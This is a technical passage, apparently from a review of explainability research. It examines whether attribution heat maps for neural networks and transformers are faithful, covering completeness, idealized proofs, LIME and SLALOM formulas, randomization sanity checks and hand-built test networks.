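### Many heat maps have the same sum

Completeness only requires the scores in a heat map to sum to the output logit, so different heat maps can satisfy it. For a logit of 8 and two words, the scores (8, 0), (0, 8) and (4, 4) are all complete. Even a useless method that always assigns the whole logit to the first word is complete.

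The repairs that restore completeness are not unique either. Mehri and colleagues prove that a product of two complete factors remains complete if the first receives a share a of the relevance and the second a share b, for any a and b that sum to 1. So completeness alone can't justify choosing their equal split for SwiGLU over any other, or determine whether attention weights should receive relevance.

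Rescaling the scores can also correct their sum without improving the map. If the scores sum to 2 and the output is 8, multiplying every score by 4 makes the map complete. This doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so it doesn't change the result of any test that depends only on that ranking. According to Arras and colleagues, some earlier versions of LRP for transformers enforced conservation by rescaling scores this way.

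The experiments also show that improving the sum of the scores doesn't always improve their ranking much. On MNIST, Ali and colleagues found that the sums of the gradient × input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output, a severe failure of completeness. But gradient × input still had an insertion score of 0.942, only slightly lower than the repaired method's 0.948.

Mehri and colleagues measured the completeness error, the absolute difference between the output and the sum of the scores, on the same seven vision models.

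| Method | Completeness error (lower is better) | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| LRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues | 216.1 | 39.8 |

The two methods with the larger errors have the better deletion scores. The rules in the last row conserve relevance in attention and normalization, but their error is still large because they don't give biases separate scores or repair SwiGLU products. The error was 1,233 on EVA2-S, which has SwiGLU layers.

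FullGrad, which scores only the input and the biases, had an error of 0.0 with the repairs, as Mehri and colleagues had proved it would. But their best heat maps come from FullGrad+, which adds up maps from every layer, so its scores don't sum to the output even with the repairs. In a network of L layers without biases, the scores would sum to L times the output.

Arras and colleagues tested whether the methods find the subject of a sentence. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They applied the methods to the difference between the logits for the singular and plural verb forms, and counted how often the two highest-scoring words included part of the subject.

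| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Length of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |

ALTI-Logit traces the attention layers' contributions back to the words but doesn't assign the feed-forward layers' contributions to them, so its word scores alone don't sum to the logit. It was still the best method on GPT-2. On Llama, whose linear layers have no biases, LRP with constant attention weights conserves the whole logit difference. AttnLRP doesn't conserve it, but identified the subject much more often. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between model families.

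On BERT, the length of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP, although it isn't complete in any sense. This is consistent with normalization making the gradient perpendicular to the summed embedding without making it zero. But the same measure did little better than chance on Llama, so this effect of normalization can't be the whole explanation.

The test assumes that a model relies on the subject when it predicts the right verb form. Arras and colleagues counted only correct predictions, which makes this assumption more plausible, but a model could also use other clues in the sentence.

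A better explanation is that the repairs work because they stop normalization from cancelling the scores of individual words. In the transformer with one block, gradient × input gives every word except the last a score of zero, so rescaling the map cannot recover their order. Treating the normalization denominator as a constant restores these scores. The same change also corrects the sum, which would explain why normalization matters so much in the tests while the bias terms hardly matter.

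Developers already accept this trade-off. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why the language models Qwen3 and Olmo 3 make mistakes on common benchmarks. They chose it because it had done well in earlier faithfulness tests, although they knew it relaxes conservation. For each mistake, they explained the difference in logit between the wrong token and a better alternative. The heat maps were informative for some mistakes but not for others.

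## Proofs made for simplified transformers

Results proved directly for transformers don't have to be extended from ReLU networks to attention, but the proofs still use idealized networks that leave out parts of real models. Some of these networks have only one layer, and some have no information about word order.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

Many developers read attention weights as explanations, since a transformer computes them anyway. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued from experiments that the weights don't explain a model's output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those experiments left the question open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) instead derives formulas to compare attention weights with two kinds of attribution method.

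Their idealized network classifies a text as positive or negative. It adds a position vector to each word's vector and passes the sums to a single layer of attention heads. Only the query of a special classification token matters for the output. If p_t is the attention weight on token t, and v_t is that token's value after the final linear layer (a single number), one head outputs

f = Σ_t p_t v_t,

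and the model averages the heads. It has no further layers, skip connections, feed-forward layers or layer normalization, so gradient × input doesn't suffer from the zero sums that normalization causes.

LIME is an attribution method that needs only the model's outputs. It randomly picks how many words to delete and which ones, then replaces every occurrence of those words with a placeholder for unknown words. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to texts with few deletions. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

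The table gives the formulas for one head and a text without repeated words. Here q_t is the match score of word t, and p′_t and v′_t are the weight and value of the placeholder at the same position.

| Method | Score of word t |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | p_t |
| Gradient × input | p_t v_t + q_t p_t (v_t − f) |
| LIME | 1.5 · (p_t v_t − p′_t v′_t) |

The formula for gradient × input is exact. Its first term comes from changing the word's value, and its second from changing how much attention the word receives. The LIME formula is an approximation for long texts that fill only a small part of the available positions.

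Attention weights are never negative and don't account for the values. A word with a weight of 0.3 and a value of −5 lowers the output by 1.5, but its attention score is 0.3. In a review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, every method gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. The word with the highest attention score was "popular."

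They trained the one-layer model on film reviews to check the formulas. The gradient formula is an exact identity, and it matched the computed gradients as expected. For a 99-word review, the LIME formula came close to the scores from five runs of the standard software, even though some words occurred more than once. Over the whole test set, the distance between predicted and actual LIME scores averaged 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the scores.

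### What the LIME formula leaves out

If every token has the same value, the head outputs that value whatever the text contains, so LIME must give every word a score of zero. But the formula gives a nonzero score to any word that receives more attention than the placeholder.

Deleting a word also changes the attention weights on all the other tokens. With N positions, each of these weights changes by order 1/N². The proof omits each token's change separately, but N such changes add up to order 1/N, the same order as the score itself.

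The factor of 1.5 is wrong too. If all match scores are equal, the model is exactly linear in the words present, and a linear fit recovers each word's effect with a factor of 1. The proof treats all numbers of deletions as equally likely even among texts in which a given word survives, although a word is more likely to survive when LIME deletes few others. With both corrections, the score in the same limit is

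p_t (v_t − f) − p′_t (v′_t − f).

The factor doesn't affect the ranking of the words, but the missing term can. Lopardo and colleagues consider it an advantage of LIME that a word with v_t = 0 loses its influence however much attention it receives. But suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words with values 4 and 0, so it outputs 2. Replacing the second word with a placeholder that attracts almost no attention raises the output to nearly 4. The second word therefore had a large influence, because it took attention away from the first. Gradient × input includes this competition through the difference v_t − f.

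The main argument against attention weights doesn't depend on these details, since the weights are computed without v_t. The LIME formula also relies on an unusual treatment of padding, the filler that brings every text to the same length. In this model, padding receives attention like any other token, which keeps the effect of each deletion small. Transformers used in practice normally mask the padding, so deleting words from a short text can redistribute much of the attention.

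For deeper models, Lopardo and colleagues offer only a small experiment. In a six-layer classifier, they compared LIME's scores for one review with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. This suggests some relation between the scores and the weights, but the experiment doesn't test either formula.

### Why some transformers cannot add up word scores

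An additive function gives each word a number and sums them. If "perfect" gets 1.5, two occurrences add 3 to the total. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any maximum length of two or more words, no choice of weights makes its idealized transformer compute such a function on all texts up to that length. The only exceptions are functions that are constant or depend on the first word alone. The result also covers additive functions in which a word's number depends on its position.

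The proof uses an input of one word repeated k times. All match scores are then equal, so each copy gets an attention weight of 1/k, and the weighted average of the k identical values is that same value. The next layer therefore receives the same vector for every k, and by the same argument so does every later layer. An additive function's output, however, would have to change with each added copy.

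Skip connections, feed-forward layers and layer normalization don't affect the argument, because they process identical tokens identically. The proof also works for any number of heads, causal attention and trained weights. In these respects it covers far more of a real transformer than the one-layer formulas do.

The theorem's restrictive premises are that the network has no position vectors, that it treats the classification token as an ordinary word, and that the texts vary in length. If every input has the same number of tokens, n, equal attention produces the sum of the values divided by n, which is additive. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out additive functions in a vision transformer that always receives the same number of patches, or when a method such as LIME replaces words without shortening the text.

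The proof also fails when the model has a real classification token. If BERT attends equally to that token and to n words, one entry of the resulting vector can hold the sum of the word scores divided by n + 1. Another entry, to which only the classification token contributes, can hold 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the sum, and a feed-forward layer can approximate this division for texts up to a fixed length. In GPT-2, the last token's position vector encodes n, so the network can multiply the average word score by n to get the sum.

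Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that position vectors make lengths distinguishable in theory. They argue that the feed-forward layer would still have to undo softmax for every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with length. The construction above needs only one division or multiplication, so this argument doesn't show that practical transformers can't do addition. Whether training finds such a solution is an empirical question.

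### Do trained transformers learn to add?

Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their usual position vectors, on artificial texts drawn from a ten-word vocabulary. The texts averaged 15 words, and the correct log odds (the difference between the two logits) were the sum of fixed word scores. The researchers then gave the models texts that repeated "perfect" a growing number of times, so the correct log odds changed linearly with the number of repeats. A small dense ReLU network followed this line well, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers.

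That test uses inputs far from the models' training data, in which only one word in twenty was "perfect". But the same behaviour appears on very short texts. A four-layer BERT scored "perfect" at 2.5 whether it appeared once or twice, and scored "worst" at −2.6 when it appeared once and −2.5 when it appeared twice. An additive model that fits these four scores must score "worst perfect" at −2.6, but BERT scored it at 0.0.

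This matters for guarantees that assume an additive or linear target. If a model has learned a linear function, its gradient gives the exact coefficients. SHAP has a similar guarantee for additive functions. A researcher who uses a heat map to learn about the data, and not just about the model, relies on such a guarantee. The guarantees remain true, but they don't apply to a transformer that has learned something else. Leemann and colleagues computed SHAP scores for repeated copies of "perfect", each of which should have received 1.5. The scores from BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

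They conclude more broadly that additive explanations can't describe transformers accurately. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which only rules out exact equality over texts of all lengths. A linear model can still be a good approximation for small changes to one text. Completeness doesn't require an additive model, since integrated gradients satisfies it for any smooth function.

### Two scores for each word

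As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each word a value v and an importance s. It predicts the log odds as

F = Σ_i p_i v_i, with p = softmax(s₁, …, s_n).

A word's value is the output for a text containing only that word, and its importance determines its weight relative to the other words. In the BERT example, values of 2.5 and −2.6 with equal importances predict −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to the observed 0.0. SLALOM uses the same formula as a single head in the model of Lopardo and colleagues, without the position vectors, so it approximates a deep transformer with a one-layer one.

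Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM. They also prove that 2V − 1 queries are enough to recover the scores for a vocabulary of V words if the model is exactly a SLALOM. The values come from one-word texts and the relative importances from two-word texts.

The table shows how well linear models and SLALOM reproduced the trained transformers' outputs on new artificial texts of the same kind as the training data. The numbers are mean squared errors in the log odds.

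| Transformer | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1 layer | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM did better than the linear model throughout, though only slightly for GPT-2. The linear model's errors were also small. The true log odds have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs varied by a similar amount, a linear model would explain more than 90 percent of the variation. Leemann and colleagues also fitted an additive model with separate scores for each position, which had larger errors than the linear model. The additive model includes the linear model as a special case, so the difference must come from the fitting procedure.

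Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten tokens from real film reviews and used each method to predict the change in output. The more accurate version of SLALOM had about 70 percent less squared error than the next best method, an LRP variant for transformers, but it did not rank words better than SHAP. Both averaged 0.032 on a ranking test where lower is better, compared with 0.041 for LRP and 0.094 for LIME.

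Such rankings require combining SLALOM's two scores into one. Leemann and colleagues correctly derive the effect of slightly reducing a word's presence, p_i (v_i − F), but then drop F and rank the words by v_i · exp(s_i). Like the LIME formula, this score omits the competition between words. For two equally important words with values 4 and 0, the correct effects are 1 and −1, but the simplified scores are in the ratio 4 to 0.

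### Scores for layers

Two preprints from 2026 score parts of a transformer instead of its inputs, so their results don't directly show which words matter. They are relevant because they compare importance scores with the effect of removal.

In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) rank a language model's layers by how much the loss rises when they bypass each layer, and by how much each layer's weights change during fine-tuning. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters. Bypassing early layers raised the loss most, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. The correlation was close to zero in two larger transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and positive in Mamba models, which process text through a running state instead of attention.

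The contrast also appears inside Zamba2, a model that combines both designs. Its attention blocks, which make up 17 percent of the layers, received 36 percent of the fine-tuning changes but accounted for only 10 percent of the damage from bypassing layers.

Abbes and colleagues attribute the pattern in transformers to the way changes travel along skip connections. An early layer's contribution passes through every later block, so bypassing that layer can disrupt more of the computation than bypassing a later one. Their explanation covers bypassing and fine-tuning but not gradients. In their transformers, gradient-based layer scores agreed more with bypassing than with fine-tuning.

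Their theorem adds little to this explanation. It assumes that the first layer contributes much more than the others and that most of the signal for fine-tuning is in the late layers, which is close to what it should prove. It then bounds the early half's share of the bypassing damage from below by

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L),

where L is the number of layers, κ reflects how much larger the first layer's contribution is, and β limits the derivative of each block. For κ = 100 and β = 0.1, this guarantees a share of 13 percent with 32 layers and 0.3 percent with 64. An even distribution would give 50 percent. Abbes and colleagues state that the bound doesn't vanish with depth, but it does.

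According to the companion theorem for state-space models, the family that includes Mamba, each half of the network has about half the damage. But the proof's estimate of a layer's damage shrinks with distance from the output. If the estimate halved with each layer back from the output, almost all the damage would be in the late half. Mamba also has skip connections, so skip connections by themselves can't explain the difference between the two families. The measurements are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorems.

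The paper's related-work section also misstates a basic result about integrated gradients. It says the paper that introduced the method proved that no attribution method can satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness together. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature that changes the prediction, and implementation invariance requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients satisfies all three on differentiable functions. It is implementation invariant because it uses only the function's gradients, and Sarpong and Commey describe its completeness as a theorem. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if the input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score.

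### Scores for attention heads

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) contains experiments but no proof. Ye trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Each model has 16 attention heads and four feed-forward layers. Ye scored these 20 components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, then replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell.

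The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting run it was −0.18. In the sorting models, the gradient tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last.

Removing the two most overrated components from each sorting model lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on average, while removing the two most underrated lowered it by 14. The 36-point loss emphasized in the abstract for underrated components comes from the reversal task, where the gradient did well.

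Ye explains the sorting result by redundancy. Removing one overrated head caused an average drop of 3.1 points, but removing all of them together caused a drop of 43.8. He calls this 14 times the damage the individual results predict, but he compares it with the average drop for one head instead of the sum. With about 3.5 overrated heads per run, the individual drops add up to roughly 11 points, so the joint drop is about four times as large. This is still strong evidence of redundancy. It also means that the gradient's high ratings for these heads were partly correct, and that removing one head at a time underestimated their importance.

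### What each proof covers

| Result | Depth | Skip connections | Normalization | Feed-forward layers | Trained weights | Tests beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient formula of Lopardo and colleagues | One layer | Left out | Left out | Left out | Covered | None |
| LIME formula of Lopardo and colleagues | One layer | Left out | Left out | Left out | Covered if attention and values stay bounded | Reviews with repeated words; LIME compared with first-layer attention in a six-layer model |
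| No additive functions, Leemann and colleagues | Any | Covered | Covered by the same argument | Covered | Covered | BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with position vectors and up to 12 layers |
| Opposed layer scores, Abbes and colleagues | Any, but the bound weakens with depth | Covered | Covered at the start of each block | Covered as part of a block | Covered only under assumptions about where the scores concentrate | Pretrained transformers with up to 70 billion parameters, state-space models and hybrids |
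| Misranked components, Ye | No proof | No proof | No proof | No proof | No proof | Small four-layer models trained on two tasks |

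## How to test whether a result transfers

Finding out whether a proof's conclusion holds on a real network requires testing it on that network, because knowing which of the network's components the proof leaves out doesn't settle the question. The following procedure needs access to the network's weights and enough computing time to train several smaller networks.

1. List the premises of the proof and, next to each, the step that uses it.
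2. Measure each premise on the target network.
3. Measure the conclusion on the target network, with a tolerance fixed before seeing any results.
4. Build a series of networks from the idealized one to the target, adding one component at a time. Measure each at initialization and after training, with several random seeds.
5. Run the attribution method on networks whose reasoning is known by construction.

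### Measuring the premises

A proof may hold under weaker assumptions than it states. For example, the recovery theorem for guided backpropagation assumes Gaussian weights but requires only isotropic filters, so the relevant test is whether a trained network's filters are isotropic rather than whether its weights are Gaussian.

| Premise | Step that uses it | Measurement on the target network |
|---|---|---|
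| No biases | Doubling the input doubles every logit | Share of the output due to biases; logits for the inputs 0, x/4 and 2x |
| Orthogonal weight vectors of equal length | Similarity to the image increases from one layer to the next | Angles and lengths of the weight vectors, as Zheng and colleagues measured in VGG-16 |
| No negative entries in the backward pass | Each layer narrows the cone of possible heat maps | Share of relevance that passes through negative entries |
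| A minimum attention weight | Each layer brings the rows of attention rollout closer together | Smallest attention weight in each layer |

One measurement per premise may not be enough. Consider

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + 5) + ReLU(b − 5)

at a = b = 10. The output is 20, and the two biases contribute +5 and −5, so their net share of the output is zero. Doubling the input gives exactly 40. The network looks free of biases, but it outputs 5 for a zero input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the scores 10 and 5, while gradient × input gives 10 and 10. Adding up the absolute values of the bias terms would also have exposed the problem.

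### Measuring the conclusion

The right tolerance depends on what the heat map is for. A developer who only wants to know whether a classifier relied more on the dog or the snow can accept large errors in individual pixels, as long as the heat map ranks the two regions correctly. Choosing the tolerance after the test makes it easy to pick one that the result meets.

The measurement also needs two points of comparison. One is the error between unrelated heat maps, which shows how bad a result can be. The other is the error on a network that meets every premise. If an exact identity fails on that network by more than rounding error, the software doesn't match the theorem.

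Sixt and colleagues chose their three test networks to cover shallow and deep designs, networks with and without skip connections, and one or several dense layers. Agreement across such different networks is good evidence that a result generalizes. But if VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had disagreed, nobody could have told which of their many differences was responsible. Adding one component at a time avoids this problem, and measuring before and after training separates the effect of the architecture from that of the learned weights.

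Training with different seeds shows how much a result varies, but a few seeds can't establish that a property holds for nearly all networks. If the property holds for all five seeds tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If it holds for all of 50 seeds, that limit falls to 6 percent. Saved copies from a single training run can't replace separate seeds. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of attribution methods stay very consistent within one run but can differ greatly between architectures, datasets and test protocols.

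### Reading the four outcomes

| | The conclusion holds | The conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| The premise holds | The proof explains the result if its other premises hold too. The developer can then expect it on other networks that meet them. | Another premise, the measurement, the software or the proof is at fault. If the proof only covers most random networks, this one may be an exception. |
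| The premise fails | The developer can rely on the conclusion for this network and similar inputs, but has no general guarantee. A proof with weaker premises may exist. | The result doesn't transfer to this network. The failed premise is a likely cause, but the developer has to restore it to be sure. |

LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 belongs in the lower left, because it converged despite its negative entries. VGG-16 with biases belongs in the lower right for the equivalence of gradient × input and integrated gradients. Hesse and colleagues restored the premise by training VGG-16 without biases, which almost removed the disagreement between the two methods. This second experiment showed that the biases were the cause, which the first could not show alone.

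### A design for ResNet-50

The proposed experiment tests whether f(x) = ∇f(x) · x holds for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The proof assumes that the network has no biases, which it needs for the scaling step, f(kx) = k f(x). This is the only assumption that the ResNet-50 violates once its batch-normalization statistics are frozen.

A test of this premise folds each batch normalization into the convolution before it, records the resulting biases, and then computes the logits for a zero input and for x/4, x/2 and 2x. The input x must be the preprocessed image, because preprocessing subtracts a constant from every pixel, which acts like a bias.

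For the conclusion, let f be the logit of the predicted class minus the average of all 1,000 logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes no probability but would change the error, and subtracting the average removes this ambiguity. On 1,000 validation images, compute

error = |f(x) − ∇f(x) · x| / f(x).

A test could allow an error of at most 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the images. Srinivas and Fleuret's identity shows that this error equals the net share of the output due to biases. For this result, measuring that share therefore tests the conclusion and can't also independently check the premise.

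| Network | What it adds | Error predicted by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | A plain chain of 50 layers without biases | 0 |
| B | Skip connections | 0 |
| C | Batch normalization that divides by the standard deviation but subtracts no mean and has no β | 0 |
| D | The mean and β | No prediction |
| E | A bias in the last dense layer, which completes the standard ResNet-50 | No prediction |

The test uses at least five training seeds for each network. Network A may not train with ordinary starting weights, but Balduzzi and colleagues' linear initialization worked for plain networks of almost 200 layers.

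In common software, a new batch-normalization layer starts with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and β = 0. Freezing it in that state makes measurements at initialization misleading, because the layer adds no bias and network D passes perfectly for that reason alone. Running training images through the network first gives the layer realistic statistics.

An error in A, B or C beyond rounding would point to a software fault. If C passes and D fails, the constants in batch normalization cause the failure, not its rescaling. If the trained network E stays within the tolerance, completeness transfers to it even though the premise fails. Comparing the heat maps with those from integrated gradients would then show whether the biases are negligible or cancel out, as they do in the example with +5 and −5.

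### The weight-randomization test

The best-known test of attribution methods on real networks checks a single conclusion, that the heat map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the heat maps before and after. The cascading version randomizes the layers from the top down until no trained weights remain. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained.

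The test covered the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation hardly did, so it failed the test. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, also failed.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Suppose three pixels have the values 8, 4 and 1, and two random networks have the gradients (0.9, −1, 0.8) and (−0.7, 0.9, −1.1). The scores are then (7.2, −4, 0.8) and (−5.6, 3.6, −1.1). The two maps rank the pixels in the same order if the signs are dropped, which gives a rank correlation of 1, but in opposite orders if the signs are kept, which gives −1. On Inception v3, the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon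 as the top layers were randomized, but a bird remained visible in the maps because multiplying by the input puts the image back into them.

Comparing signed maps can also mislead. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the last layer sometimes changed only the sign of a z⁺ map, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit when applied to such a network, even though the labels were unrelated to the digit's shape.

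The choice of task affects the outcome too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) warns that results also depend on how the weights are randomized, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* obtained identical results with truncated normal and uniform weights.

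Passing the randomization test establishes very little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that filled the map with new random numbers each time would also have low similarity.

### Why noisy maps do well in the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this point for the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. For maps A and B, one of its two factors is

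(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C = 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of about 0.5, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Among maps without negative covariance, unrelated ones therefore get the lowest similarity, which counts as the best score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared distance.

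Low similarity between the attribution maps from before and after randomization can come from the changed weights or from noise already in the maps. A simple control is to compare the maps for two nearly identical images on the unchanged network. If those maps are already dissimilar, low similarity after randomization is weak evidence that the weights matter.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of upper layers can make the output depend on it. Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When they randomized one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network. How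 much a faithful map should change under this test therefore differs between VGG-16 and ResNet-34.

Their main theorem concerns a single neuron whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Its inputs are non-negative activations from the trained layers below. Every activation in a group L is at least K times as large as every activation in a group S. Given that L's total contribution to the neuron is positive, the probability that S contributes at least as much is at most

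½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(|S|/|L|)),

where |S| and |L| are the sizes of the groups. The proof uses the fact that both totals are Gaussian, so their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution. (The theorem states this as the exact probability, but the proof only establishes an upper bound.)

For two groups of equal size and K = 10, the bound is about 3 percent, compared with 25 percent if the groups were equally strong. Large activations are therefore likely to remain dominant under random weights. But if the small activations outnumber the large ones by 100 to 1, the bound rises to 25 percent and the advantage disappears. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks and found them to be fairly low.

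Extending the argument from activations to heat maps requires a further premise. If two inputs feed only into the same neuron and both raise its sum, the one that contributes more must receive at least as large a score. Gradient × input, Shapley values and the αβ version of LRP meet this condition. Guided backpropagation doesn't, because it leaves out the multiplication by the activation, so the argument doesn't cover one of the methods it was meant to explain. The step from one neuron to many random layers rests on experiments rather than proof.

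### The reply about small activations

Zheng and colleagues tested whether large activations explain why some maps survive randomization. In a pretrained VGG-16, they sent back either the largest 10 percent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 percent of those above zero. They did this for one layer after another, using guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule, and measured how closely each map aligned with the image.

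Large and small activations gave clearly different results when the starting layer was low, but the difference shrank to zero as the starting layer moved up. Zheng and colleagues conclude that activation size doesn't determine the insensitivity, since small activations alone produce the same explanation.

The experiment is good evidence that large activations aren't necessary for maps that start high in the network. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns contributions to a random neuron's output and this VGG-16 had no random weights. The layers below the starting point may erase the difference between the two signals, as Sixt and colleagues' convergence measure suggests for all three methods.

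Equal alignment with the image also doesn't prove that two maps are equal. If the image is (1, 0), the maps (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it but are perpendicular to each other. Comparing the two maps directly would be a stricter test.

### The conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began their study because occlusion tests and randomization tests ranked the methods differently. In their occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. On the three trained networks named above, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomization test ranks those three gradient methods higher.

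The two results are compatible because they support different conclusions. Blurring an object's outline may harm the prediction regardless of which class the map was meant to explain. A method that finds outlines can therefore do well in the occlusion test without showing why the network preferred one class to another. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

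Occlusion tests also have a weakness, since a heat map can score well even when the channels behind the original prediction are silenced. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized heat maps directly for the insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first. These maps scored highest on every architecture tested. They then silenced the channels that had supported the prediction on the original image until the prediction's probability had halved. After this, the optimized maps on convolutional networks kept about 80 percent of their insertion score.

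The highlighted pixels controlled the output, but largely through a different computation from the one the map was meant to explain. On a vision transformer, the same kind of optimization could produce the target class from a black image. Ordinary attribution methods don't optimize for the test this way, so they may not fail as badly. But a high insertion score alone can't show that a map reflects the computation behind the original prediction.

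### Networks built by hand

When someone builds a network by hand, they know how it works. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) sets the weights of four recurrent networks so that they solve tasks on artificial languages perfectly. All five attribution methods it tests fail to produce the expected heat maps. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs handcrafted networks with artificial data and known attribution scores. It also includes trained networks, since success on handcrafted ones may not carry over to them. Partial knowledge of a network can be enough to test a method, as with the masked VGG-16, which could not use the bottom of the image.

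*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Simple operations on a token become feed-forward layers, and operations that select and average tokens become attention heads. For example, one program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks, so the text "x a c x" produces 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

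At this head, the last letter has four attention weights of 1/4, the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the output is 1/2. Tracr multiplies its match scores by 100 to make attention nearly all-or-nothing, so each selected letter has a match score of 100. At the input to the attention layer, the formula for gradient × input in a one-layer model therefore gives each x an attribution of 0.25 + 100 · 0.25 · 0.5 = 12.75 and each other letter an attribution of −12.5. The attributions sum correctly to 0.5, but each is about 25 times as large as the output in magnitude.

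Even when the network's mechanism is known, the correct scores depend on which change the heat map should measure, and the tester has to specify that. The letter a adds nothing to the count of x's, which suggests a score of zero. But deleting it raises the fraction of x's from 1/2 to 2/3, which suggests a negative score.

Tracr also compiles transformers without layer normalization, the component that causes the most trouble for gradient × input. A method could therefore pass every test on compiled transformers and still produce a blank map on BERT. Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might depend on features that only real models have, so a method that fails on compiled transformers could still work on trained ones.

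A compiled transformer is useful because we know exactly how it works, but making it more realistic can destroy that knowledge. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed a sorting program's internal vectors into fewer dimensions. The compressed transformer still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. It had apparently replaced a separate marker for each target position with a single number, so the program was no longer an exact description of how it worked.

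### Rewriting the network to meet a premise

Another way to apply a theorem is to rewrite the target network so that it meets the theorem's premises but computes the same function. Srinivas and Fleuret do this for any ReLU network by adding an extra input for the biases, although part of the output is then attributed to that input instead of the image.

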